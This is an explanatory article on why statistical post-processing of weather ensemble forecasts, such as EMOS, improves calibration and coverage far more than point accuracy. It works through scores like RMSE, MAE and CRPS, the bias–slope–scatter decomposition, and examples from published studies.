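# Why statistical post-processing improves forecast calibration more than point accuracy, and how to measure each

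## An ensemble forecast, its correction, and what one study found

Statistical post-processing corrects a forecast by comparing past forecasts with their outcomes, estimating how the forecasts tend to go wrong, and adjusting the next one accordingly. Meteorologists have done this since the early 1970s. The correction can improve both point accuracy and calibration. Point accuracy is how close the forecast's single best number comes to the outcome. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them. Comparisons of corrected and uncorrected forecasts commonly find a large gain in calibration but a gain of only a few per cent in point accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, which has long archives of forecasts and new outcomes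 every day.

### Reading an ensemble

A weather model computes the future state of the atmosphere from an estimate of its present state. The estimate is never exact, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, small initial errors can grow into large ones within days. Forecasters therefore run the model many times to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble, in which each forecast is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issued its first ensemble forecasts in 1992 and now produces 51 members at a time. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the method, one member, the control, uses the best available data, and the other 50 start from slightly altered conditions and use slightly altered versions of the model. Since July 2025, ECMWF has also run a second ensemble that uses an AI model in place of the physical equations.

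Designers aim to make every ensemble member equally likely, as the British Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* explains, so a forecaster can estimate probabilities by counting members. If 15 of 50 members show rain, the chance of rain is 30%. For a quantity such as temperature or air pressure, the forecaster can use the mean or median of the members as a point forecast, and the range from the lowest member to the highest as a prediction interval.

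Suppose the ensemble has $K$ members and the outcome behaves like one more member. If all $K+1$ numbers are ranked, the outcome is equally likely to take any place. It lies outside the ensemble's range only if it comes first or last, so it should fall inside with probability $(K-1)/(K+1)$. This is 4/6, or 66.7%, for five members and 49/51, or 96.1%, for 50 members. Forecasters call this probability the nominal coverage, and the share of outcomes that actually fall inside the coverage.

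Raw ensembles, meaning uncorrected ones, usually miss their nominal coverage, for two reasons.

One is bias, the average difference between point forecast and outcome. ECMWF's physics-based model has grid points about 9 km apart and its AI model about 30 km apart, while a thermometer stands at a single spot, perhaps in a valley that the grid smooths away. Some bias also comes from how the model represents the ground and the air just above it. Haiden (2026), in the slides *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, maps the night-time bias in current forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground, made five days ahead, and finds that it adds substantially to the total error in some areas and depends strongly on the season. A bias that persists for weeks is easy to learn from recent errors, but when the bias changes with the season, old errors are a poor guide,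 which matters for the choice of training data below.

The other is too little spread, where spread means the standard deviation of the members. In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) attribute the uncertainty in a weather forecast to the starting conditions, the conditions at the edges of a regional model, the model's physics, and the numerical methods that solve its equations. Most ensembles vary only some of these, and only partially. An error shared by all the members does not add to the spread, so the outcome can fall outside their range. Raftery and colleagues checked this on a five-member ensemble at the University of Washington. Its range should have contained 66.7% of outcomes, but it contained 54% for sea-level pressure and 29% for temperature.

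The spread was still informative. Forecast errors tended to be larger on days when the members disagreed more. The correlation between daily average spread and daily average error was 0.42 for pressure and a weak 0.18 for temperature. An ensemble's spread can therefore indicate which days are more uncertain even when its size is wrong.

Despite two decades of better models, ensembles still tend to be too narrow, or underdispersed, at ground stations. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared ECMWF's two ensembles with wind measurements at 9,246 stations between July and November 2025. Both were strongly underdispersed and slightly biased, especially at short range. Ensembles can also be too wide. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists too much spread in ECMWF's AI ensemble between days 2 and 8 for a range of variables, including temperature about a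 kilometre and a half up. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that the physics-based ensemble had too much spread along the storm tracks before an upgrade in November 2024, which cut the excess by about a tenth. Ensembles have a strong tendency to be too narrow for weather near the ground and a few days ahead, but a correction method also has to handle ensembles that are too wide.

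### Four measures

Write $y_i$ for the outcome in case $i$, $\mu_i$ for the point forecast, and $n$ for the number of cases. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |y_i-\mu_i| \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\mu_i)^2}$$

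The MAE and RMSE are both in the units of the quantity being forecast, such as degrees or millibars. The RMSE squares the errors, which gives large misses extra weight, so it is never smaller than the MAE. Neither measure depends on the forecast's spread, so doubling the width of every prediction interval would leave both unchanged.

Coverage uses only the intervals. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper ends of the interval in case $i$, then

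$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\{l_i\le y_i\le u_i\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A coverage of 54% against a nominal 66.7% means that the intervals are too narrow, or badly centred, or both. Coverage examines one interval and leaves the rest of the distribution unexamined, which is why forecasters have further tests of calibration. It also takes no account of width, so they usually report the average width beside it, as a measure of sharpness: how narrow the forecasts are, whatever the outcomes.

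The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole forecast at once. It needs a predictive distribution, a forecast that gives a probability for every possible value of the outcome. Let $F(t)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome will be $t$ or less. Once the outcome $y$ is in, the right answer for each threshold $t$ is simply 0 (if $y$ was above it) or 1 (if it was not). The CRPS takes the gap between the forecast probability and the right answer, squares it, and adds up the squares over all thresholds:

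$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbb{1}\{t\ge y\}\big)^2\,dt$$

A lower CRPS is better. If the forecast is a single number $x$, the gap is 1 for every threshold between $x$ and $y$ and 0 everywhere else, so the integral is the distance $|x-y|$. The average CRPS of single-number forecasts is therefore their MAE, and the CRPS keeps the same units when the forecasts are full distributions.

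For an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_K$ the integral becomes a sum, which Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, give in this form:

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K|x_i-y|-\frac1{2K^2}\sum_{i=1}^K\sum_{j=1}^K|x_i-x_j|$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between the members, and it is subtracted from the first to account for the uncertainty the ensemble expresses. This subtraction is small when the members cluster together, even if they are far from the outcome. Spreading the members widely makes it larger but also tends to increase the first term.

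### How EMOS corrects an ensemble

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a regression that turns an ensemble into a corrected predictive distribution. It came from Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, and it remains one of the most widely used methods according to *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026). For members $X_1,\dots,X_m$ with variance $S^2$, the forecast is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

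$$N\big(a+b_1X_1+\dots+b_mX_m,\;\; c+dS^2\big)$$

The first expression is the mean of the curve, which serves as the point forecast. The coefficients $b_1,\dots,b_m$ weight the members, and together with the constant $a$ they remove the bias. The second expression is the variance, where $c$ is a fixed amount of uncertainty that applies every day and $d$ determines how much the width responds to disagreement among that day's members. If disagreement has been unrelated to the size of recent errors, the fit drives $d$ towards zero, and every forecast made with those coefficients gets the same width. The variance can also be smaller than the ensemble's own, so the method doesn't assume that the ensemble is too narrow.

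To find the coefficients, Gneiting and colleagues take the 40 most recent days for which both forecasts and observations exist. For any trial set of coefficients they can write down the distribution that EMOS would have issued in each past case, and score it against what happened. The normal distribution makes this cheap, because its CRPS needs no numerical integration. With mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and standardised error $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$,

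$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. A standard search algorithm then adjusts the coefficients until the average score over the 40 days stops falling. The next day the window slides forward by one day and the fitting starts again. The search has no guarantee of reaching the best possible coefficients and can depend on where it starts, though starting values from past experience usually work well.

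For example, on 25 May 2000 the five members of the Washington ensemble forecast pressures from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars for two days later at Hope Airport in British Columbia. The fitted weights on the members were 0.38, 0.36, −0.16, 0.01 and 0.29, with $c=5.74$ and $d=0.00$. The standard deviation was therefore the square root of 5.74, or about 2.4 millibars. The central interval with nominal coverage 66.7% ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9, about a third of the ensemble's range. The observation fell at the 28th percentile of the EMOS distribution, or about 1008.2. The point forecast of 1009.6 was about 1.4 millibars too high, and the formula above gives a CRPS of about 0.9.

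Two of those coefficients look odd. The negative weight would mean that a higher forecast from one member lowers the predicted pressure. Gneiting and colleagues attribute it to three members that started from the same American centre's data and were so highly correlated (0.93 to 0.97) that the regression could not separate their contributions. A variant that forbids negative weights forecast equally well and was easier to interpret. The zero for $d$ reflects a period of weeks when spread barely predicted forecast error. The correlation between the two was 0.11 in those weeks, compared with 0.33 over the whole half-year.

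Statisticians more often fit such models by maximum likelihood than by minimising the CRPS. Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients that make the past observations most probable, but it penalises a miss by the square of its standardised size, so a few bad days can make the forecast intervals wider than necessary. Gneiting and colleagues tried both methods. For temperature, the maximum-likelihood intervals covered 72.7% of outcomes against a nominal 66.7%, while the minimum-CRPS intervals covered 68.6% and were narrower.

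The length of the window is a compromise between keeping up with the season and getting steadier coefficients. In tests of every length from 19 to 62 days, errors fell sharply up to about 30 days, stayed level until 45, and then crept up. Windows under 30 days also produced intervals that were too narrow. Kocsis and Baran use 60 days for their wind forecasts, because a 30-day window gave unstable results for forecasts more than ten days ahead. They also fit a separate model for each station. Since the altered members of a modern ensemble are statistically interchangeable, they replace the individual weights with a single coefficient on the ensemble mean. They cut the bell curve off at zero because wind speed cannot be negative.

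EMOS has several alternatives. Bayesian model averaging, the method of Raftery and colleagues, puts a bell curve around each bias-corrected member and averages the curves, giving more weight to members that have done well recently. Quantile regression estimates each percentile of the outcome directly, without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Neural networks can replace the linear formulas of EMOS and take extra inputs, such as cloud cover or a station's altitude, while still being trained on the CRPS. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast should never shift the predicted distribution downwards, and estimates the rest from past cases. In *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*, Gneiting (2014) concludes from the comparisons up to that date that the best method depends on the ensemble, the weather variable and the forecast range.

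### Sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest

The 2005 EMOS study tested the method on the Washington ensemble, five runs of one regional weather model that started from the analyses of different forecasting centres. It used 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the north-western United States and British Columbia, on 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000. Gneiting and colleagues compared EMOS with three alternatives. The first was the raw ensemble. The second was a bias-corrected ensemble, in which they replaced each member with the prediction of its own straight-line regression, fitted over the same 40-day window. The third was climatology, a forecast based only on past outcomes, here a bell curve fitted to the pressures observed in the training window.

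| Forecast | RMSE (mb) | MAE (mb) | Coverage of 66.7% interval | Average width (mb) | CRPS (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 5.83 | 4.72 | 67.0% | 11.83 | 3.32 |
| Raw ensemble | 2.73 | 2.11 | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 |
| Bias-corrected ensemble | 2.69 | 2.08 | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 |
| EMOS | 2.48 | 1.97 | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 |

In the table, bias-correcting the raw ensemble improved RMSE and MAE by about 1.5% but worsened coverage by 13 percentage points. A correction can thus move the point forecast closer to the truth while leaving the intervals further from their nominal coverage, and checking only the RMSE would miss this.

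Correcting each member by regression narrows the ensemble because a regression predicts an average. Given a member's forecast of 1015 millibars, it returns the average pressure that followed such forecasts in the past, without the scatter of individual outcomes around it. Each corrected member moves towards the mean of the observations, so the five end up closer together. Gneiting states the general result in the 2014 review that an ensemble is necessarily underdispersed if every member is corrected to a conditional mean. The members of this ensemble also had different biases, and removing them took away spread that was accidental but somewhat useful. The average interval shrank by 30%.

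The CRPS registers the trade. It rose from 1.61 to 1.66, because the loss from narrower ranges outweighed the gain from better centring. (These figures come from a bell curve fitted to each five-member ensemble. Scored directly on the members, the two ensembles get 1.69 and 1.72, in the same order.)

EMOS improved every measure, but by very different amounts. Its RMSE was 9% lower than the raw ensemble's and its MAE 7% lower, partly because it weights the members unequally. Its CRPS was 14% lower. Coverage rose from 12.8 to 0.8 percentage points below nominal, which closed about 94% of the gap. The abstract of the 2005 paper gives the 9% and 7% as gains over the bias-corrected ensemble, but the published scores yield about 8% and 5% for that comparison.

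The EMOS intervals had better coverage than the raw ensemble range, though they were only 20% wider on average. In 28% of the forecasts they were narrower, as at Hope Airport, so part of the correction was to narrow intervals that were wider than necessary. The fitted $d$ was close to zero on most days, so the EMOS width barely changed from one forecast to the next, while the range of the five members varied widely, with little relation to the eventual error.

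Climatology has the best coverage of the four forecasts in the table, a nearly perfect 67.0%, but its intervals are two and a half times as wide as those of EMOS, its RMSE is more than double, and its CRPS is by far the worst. Forecasters who judged by coverage alone would have to prefer it. For this reason, Gneiting and colleagues state the aim of probabilistic forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Coverage is little evidence of a forecast's usefulness without the interval width or CRPS.

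These results cover one region and one spring. Pressure varies smoothly over hundreds of kilometres, so forecast errors at different stations on the same day tend to be similar, and the 39 days provide far fewer independent tests than observations. The 40-day window was also chosen by comparing scores on the same 39 days used for the evaluation. This favours EMOS, but probably only a little, since windows of 30 to 45 days scored about the same, and it could hardly account for the 25-point difference in coverage between EMOS and the bias-corrected ensemble.

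The results for surface temperature, on the same days and with the same ensemble, were different. Bias correction produced most of the improvement in accuracy, cutting the RMSE from 3.18 to 2.95 degrees, and EMOS reduced it only slightly more, to 2.91. Bias correction raised coverage only from 28.7% to 31.1%. EMOS then raised it to 68.6% by more than doubling the average width of the intervals, from 2.4 to 5.4 degrees.

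## What limits the accuracy of a point forecast

In the Washington study, regressions fitted to each member separately cut the RMSE of the ensemble mean by about 7% for temperature but only 1.5% for pressure. Part of a forecast's error repeats from case to case, and a regression can learn that part from past cases and remove it. The rest varies in ways that can't be predicted from the forecast. The repeating part was a larger share of the error for temperature than for pressure. For squared error, a few lines of algebra separate the two parts exactly and show how much accuracy a correction can gain.

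### Matching the number to the measure

A predictive distribution offers several candidates for the point forecast, and the best one depends on the error measure. Suppose the outcome $Y$ has mean $m$ under the distribution. The expected squared error of issuing the number $x$ is

$$E[(Y-x)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(m-x)^2$$

The expected squared error of a point forecast $x$ is the variance of the outcome plus $(x-m)^2$, where $m$ is the mean. The variance does not depend on $x$, so the mean minimises the RMSE. For absolute error, raising $x$ by a small step brings every outcome above $x$ closer by that step and moves every outcome below it further away by the same amount. The step therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above $x$, so the median minimises the MAE. Statisticians call squared error a consistent scoring function for the mean, and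 absolute error one for the median, because a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by issuing the mean in the first case and the median in the second.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulated daily asset price, volatile and strongly skewed, to show what happens when a forecast doesn't match the error measure. The "statistician" knows how the simulation works and issues the true mean for each day, while the "pessimist" issues 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days the statistician has a much lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher mean absolute error, or MAE (0.97 against 0.96). The median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this skewed distribution it is only 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who issues the median gets an MAE of 0.86.

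For a bell curve the mean and median coincide, so the same EMOS point forecast of pressure or temperature is best for both RMSE and MAE. For wind speed the bell curve is cut off at zero, which makes the mean larger than the median. A curve centred on 2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, for example, has a mean of 2.58 and a median of 2.40 after the cut. Issuing the median instead of the mean would raise the expected RMSE by only 0.6%, but many comparisons are decided by gains of 2% or 3%, and the penalty grows for more skewed quantities such as rainfall.

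Meteorologists mostly use squared error. Of the 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that Gneiting classed as forecasting papers, 58 used it and 8 used absolute error. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology compares temperature and wind forecasts with the Huber loss, a compromise that squares small errors but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) explains that the number that minimises this loss is a "Huber mean", which lies between the median and the mean.

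### Splitting the mean squared error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the RMSE before the square root. Let $b$ be the bias, $s_f$ and $s_y$ the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, and $r$ the correlation between them. The average of a squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, so

$$\text{MSE}=b^2+\operatorname{Var}(f-y)=b^2+s_f^2+s_y^2-2r\,s_f s_y$$

Adding and subtracting $r^2s_y^2$ turns part of the right-hand side into a perfect square:

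$$\text{MSE}=\underbrace{b^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{(s_f-r\,s_y)^2}_{\text{slope error}}+\underbrace{(1-r^2)\,s_y^2}_{\text{scatter}}$$

Meteorologists know this split from Allan Murphy, who published it in 1988 as a skill score, a measure of improvement over always forecasting the average outcome. Murphy's version divides the formula above by $s_y^2$ and subtracts the result from one, as shown in the documentation of climpred, a software package for verifying climate forecasts. Economists already had an equivalent split. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, trace it to Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, who in 1969 divided squared error into mean, slope and residual components but paid little attention to the residual.

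The slope error arises when forecasts vary too much or too little for their correlation with the outcome. If that correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the forecasts should be 80% of the standard deviation of the outcomes. If the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, the high forecasts are on average too high and the low ones too low. The scatter is the variation in the outcomes that no linear function of the forecast can account for.

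A linear correction replaces the forecast $f$ with $a+cf$. Setting $c=r\,s_y/s_f$, the ordinary regression slope, gives the forecasts a standard deviation of $r\,s_y$ and removes the slope error. The constant $a$ then shifts the forecasts to remove the bias. Shifting and scaling by a positive factor don't change the correlation, so the scatter stays the same, and the lowest RMSE that any linear correction can reach is $s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

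Suppose daily temperatures and their forecasts both have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the forecasts run 1 degree too warm on average, and the correlation between the two is 0.9. The bias adds 1 to the MSE, the slope error 0.25 and the scatter 4.75, for a total of 6 and an RMSE of 2.45 degrees. The best linear correction removes the bias and the slope error but leaves the scatter, which is nearly four-fifths of the MSE, so the RMSE falls by only 11%, to 2.18 degrees.

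Recalibrating with a curve instead of a straight line could reduce the scatter a little if the relation between forecast and outcome were nonlinear. But Dimitriadis and Puke found no evidence against a straight line in their data on inflation and financial risk, and they argue that large departures from one are unlikely for reasonably well-built forecasts. They also point out that recalibrating a forecast, with a line or a curve, only transforms it and so adds no information.

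The squared correlation $r^2$ is thus the share of the outcomes' variance that the forecast could explain after a perfect linear correction. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, drew this conclusion for the anomaly correlation, which measures how well forecast and observed departures from the seasonal normal agree. They describe its square as a measure of potential skill. The actual skill is lower by the bias and slope terms, and the RMSE alone does not show by how much. *Forecast verification using information and noise*, an ECMWF publication, criticizes the RMSE and similar scores for mixing bias with forecast uncertainty, which complicates comparisons between single runs, ensemble averages and machine-learning models.

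### What removing a bias is worth

Suppose the bias is the only removable error. Taking it out leaves an MSE of $\text{RMSE}^2-b^2$, so the proportional fall in RMSE is

$$1-\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{b}{\text{RMSE}}\right)^2}$$

| Bias as a share of RMSE | Share of the squared error | Fall in RMSE after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 75% | 56% | 34% |
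| 90% | 81% | 56% |

Removing a small bias lowers the RMSE only slightly because mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the error variance. If a forecast has an RMSE of 2 degrees and a bias of half a degree, removing the bias lowers the RMSE only to 1.94. To halve the RMSE, a correction has to remove three-quarters of the mean squared error.

By the same formula, correction improves the RMSE by a few per cent in the common case, where modellers have already tuned out most of the bias. Where a grid point represents a valley floor several hundred metres below it, the bias can be most of the error, and correction can cut the RMSE by a third or more. Adding slope error to $b^2$ gives the total removable squared error, and the formula then holds for any linear correction.

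The formula can also be solved for the size of the removable error, given a published gain. In the Washington study, the 7% gain for temperature corresponds to a constant bias of about 1.2 degrees, compared with an RMSE of 3.18 degrees, and the 1.5% gain for pressure corresponds to a bias of about half a millibar, compared with an RMSE of 2.73 millibars. These are rough equivalents, since the regressions also adjusted slopes and were fitted to earlier days than the ones they corrected.

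### Why an ensemble mean has little left to correct

Correction improved individual members of the Washington ensemble much more than it improved their mean. Gneiting and colleagues report that it cut the pressure RMSE of single members by 4% to 17%. The mean improved less partly because the members had different biases, which offset one another in the average.

Averaging ensemble members also reduces slope error. A single run contains weather detail, such as the exact position of a small storm, that may be plausible but has little chance of being right several days ahead. That detail makes the run vary as much as the real atmosphere, which is more than its skill justifies. Surcel, Zawadzki and Yau (2013), in *On the filtering properties of ensemble averaging for storm-scale precipitation forecasts*, explain that averaging filters out the unpredictable features on which the members disagree,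 and that in rainfall forecasts these occur at small scales. Averaging removes more detail on some days than on others, because how much the members agree depends on the weather situation. According to the ECMWF user guide, this makes it better than smoothing a single forecast, and the ensemble mean is generally more accurate than the control run beyond the short range, particularly for pressure and temperature.

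An idealised, unbiased ensemble shows how thorough the filter is. Every member and the outcome share a predictable part that accounts for 80% of the variance, and each also has its own independent, unpredictable part. The table gives the RMSE before and after the best linear correction, as a fraction of the outcomes' standard deviation.

| Members averaged | RMSE | RMSE after correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
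| 1 | 0.632 | 0.600 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.490 | 0.488 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.452 | 0.452 | under 0.01% |

For a single run, shrinking the forecasts towards the average outcome improves accuracy by 5%. Averaging 50 runs improves it by 29% and leaves almost nothing for a correction to improve. The average of many runs varies exactly as much as the predictable part of the outcome, so its slope error is zero. Averaging also raises the correlation with the outcome from 0.80 to 0.89, because each extra run adds another noisy estimate of the same predictable part. Shrinking cannot raise this correlation.

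Real ensembles fall short of this ideal because their members share errors. If the five Washington members had made independent errors averaging zero, the RMSE of their mean would have been about 1.4 millibars, the typical member's 3.16 divided by $\sqrt5$, but it was 2.73. A shared error that stays the same every day is a bias that a correction can remove, while one that changes unpredictably from day to day adds to the scatter. *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (2026) reports the same shortfall for ensembles of reservoir computers, simple neural networks in which only the output layer is trained. Five steps ahead, averaging reduced the error by less than the factor of $\sqrt N$ expected from $N$ independent models.

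### Adding information

A correction can beat the limit $s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}$ only by using something that the single forecast does not contain. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on large pretrained forecasting models, writes the general limit as

$$\text{MSE}=E\big[(\hat y-\mu)^2\big]+\sigma^2$$

The forecast is $\hat y$, the mean of the outcome given all available information is $\mu$, and the variance of the outcome around $\mu$ is $\sigma^2$. Better statistical methods can bring $\hat y$ closer to $\mu$, but only more information can lower $\sigma^2$.

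*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proves that adding the expected error $E(y-f\mid I)$ to any forecast $f$ built from information $I$ gives $E(y\mid I)$, which does not depend on $f$. Forecasts that use the same information therefore become identical once corrected by their exact expected errors, however good the original forecasts were. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the expected error from limited data, so a better starting forecast still helps.

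The individual members of an ensemble are one source of information beyond the ensemble mean, and EMOS can use some of it by giving each member its own weight. Gneiting and colleagues tested how much this mattered by forcing all the weights to be equal, so that EMOS used only the ensemble mean. Scores for pressure and temperature, including the MAE, RMSE and CRPS, became up to 7% worse. They report only that upper figure, but if it applied to the RMSE for pressure, the equal-weights RMSE would have been about 2.66 millibars, against 2.73 for the raw mean and 2.48 for full EMOS. Roughly a quarter of the improvement would then have come from correcting the mean, and the rest from weighting the members.

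The best weights depend on how the members' errors are correlated, as well as on each member's accuracy. Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of 1, model B's 1.1 and model C's 1.2, all without bias. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.95, while C's are independent of A's. The best weighted average of A and B has an RMSE of 0.99, barely better than A alone, and gives B a negative weight. The best average of A and C has an RMSE of 0.77, although C is the least accurate of the three. Gneiting and colleagues also distinguish a member's skill from its usefulness. When they dropped the two members that the non-negative version of EMOS had given no weight in forecasting pressure, the RMSE of the remaining three was 2.486, against 2.484 for all five.

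Weights help most when the members differ in quality. In the reservoir-computing study, an ensemble's accuracy depended heavily on whether it included a badly performing model. Weighting each model by the inverse square root of its training error beat the plain average because bad models then counted for less. Unequal weights don't help when the members are interchangeable, as ECMWF's are. Correcting such an ensemble requires information from another source, and one option is to blend forecasts from different models.

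A station's own record can also improve a point forecast. Suppose a model runs 2 degrees too warm at one station and 2 degrees too cold at another, and its errors at each otherwise have a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees. The average bias over the two stations is zero, so a single correction for both leaves the RMSE at 3.20 degrees. Separate corrections reduce it to 2.5 degrees, a 22% improvement. Both approaches start from the same forecasts, but the separate corrections also use the station's identity. Extra predictors work in the same way. If a model is too warm on clear nights and accurate on cloudy ones, a constant correction makes the forecasts for cloudy nights too cold. A correction that also uses forecast cloud cover can avoid this.

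The distinction between correcting a forecast and adding information to it also applies outside weather. Dimitriadis and Puke compared inflation forecasts from American professional forecasters with those of consumers in a University of Michigan survey. They found that the two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at telling periods of high inflation from periods of low inflation. They attribute this difference to the professionals' richer information. Recalibrating the consumers' forecasts would not supply that information.

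### When the correction makes things worse

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster knows the right coefficients. On the cases used for fitting, a least-squares regression cannot do worse than the raw forecast, because the raw forecast is one of the possible fits ($a=0$, $c=1$). Dimitriadis and Puke prove the corresponding result for a wide class of scores. The guarantee does not extend to new cases, so an improvement on the fitting data is no evidence that the correction works.

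The simplest correction subtracts the average error of the last $n$ cases. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$ around a fixed bias $b$, the estimated bias is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The expected MSE on a new case is $\sigma^2+b^2$ without the correction and $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/n$ with it, so the correction helps only if $|b|$ is larger than $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If $\sigma$ is 2.5 degrees and $n$ is 40 days, the threshold is 0.4 degrees, and correcting a bias of 0.3 degrees would increase the expected MSE.

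As a rule of thumb, fitting $p$ coefficients to $n$ independent cases multiplies the expected squared error on new cases by about $1+p/n$. The mean of a five-member EMOS forecast has six coefficients, so with 40 independent cases the squared error would rise by about 15% and the RMSE by about 7%, enough to cancel most of the gain from unequal weights. Gneiting and colleagues avoided most of this increase by pooling all the stations in the region, which gave them about 157 pressure observations a day and over 6,000 in a 40-day window. But because errors at neighbouring stations are correlated, the window held far fewer independent cases than that, which helps explain why windows under 30 days did worse. Fitting a separate model for each station captures local information but loses the benefit of pooling, so it is practical mainly when the model is small. With two coefficients for the mean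 and 60 days of data, the expected increase in RMSE is under 2%.

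## What calibration and coverage measure

A correction that hardly changes the RMSE can still change every probability a forecaster issues. In the Washington study, EMOS brought the coverage of pressure forecasts close to the nominal level. But coverage is only how often observations fall inside the prediction interval at one nominal level, averaged over all test days. A forecast can have the right coverage and still give poor probabilities on most days, so statisticians have developed stricter definitions of calibration and other tests for it.

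### Calibration and sharpness

Suppose a forecaster issues the same predictive distribution on many days, say a bell curve centred on 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. The forecaster is calibrated if the temperatures on those days follow that curve, and if the same holds for every other distribution the forecaster issues. With $F$ for the predictive distribution and $Y$ for the outcome, the condition is

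$$F(t)=P(Y\le t\mid F)\quad\text{for every threshold } t$$

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, calls this auto-calibration because it conditions only on the forecast itself. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, it means that forecast probabilities match observed frequencies.

Calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together, while sharpness depends on the forecasts alone. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows with a simulation that a forecaster can have either without the other. Each day, a number $\mu$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is then drawn from $N(\mu,1)$. Here $\mu$ represents everything anyone could know about that day's weather. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu,1)$. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and issues $N(0,2)$ every day. These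 forecasts are perfectly auto-calibrated, because $N(0,2)$ is the distribution of outcomes over all days. But they cannot distinguish one day from another, and their intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) adds a sign-reversed forecaster, who knows $\mu$ but issues $N(-\mu,1)$. This forecaster is as sharp as the ideal one, but its 90% intervals contain only 54% of outcomes.

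### Coverage at more than one level

A fair comparison of raw and corrected forecasts requires intervals with the same nominal coverage. The number of members in an ensemble determines the nominal coverage of its range, so evaluators usually compute the corrected interval at that level, as Kocsis and Baran do for their wind forecasts.

Checking coverage at a single level can mislead. Gneiting and colleagues (2007) compared three ways of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The persistence method adds each of its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed. The autoregressive method fits a time-series model to the site's own past winds. The regime-switching method also uses measurements from two nearby towers and fits a separate model to each type of weather.

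| Method | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The autoregressive method's 50% interval is clearly too wide, although the method looks the best calibrated on the 90% interval alone. It also has a worse CRPS than the regime-switching method, whose 90% intervals are 19% narrower. The average width doesn't show how much the width varies from hour to hour, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots of the widths.

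### Reading a histogram

A rank histogram tests all the levels at once. For each case, the evaluator ranks the outcome among the $K$ members and counts how often each of the $K+1$ possible ranks occurs. If the outcome behaves like one more member, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. The coverage of the ensemble's range is the share of outcomes outside the two end bars. For the raw temperature ensemble in Washington, those two bars held 71% of outcomes instead of the expected 33%.

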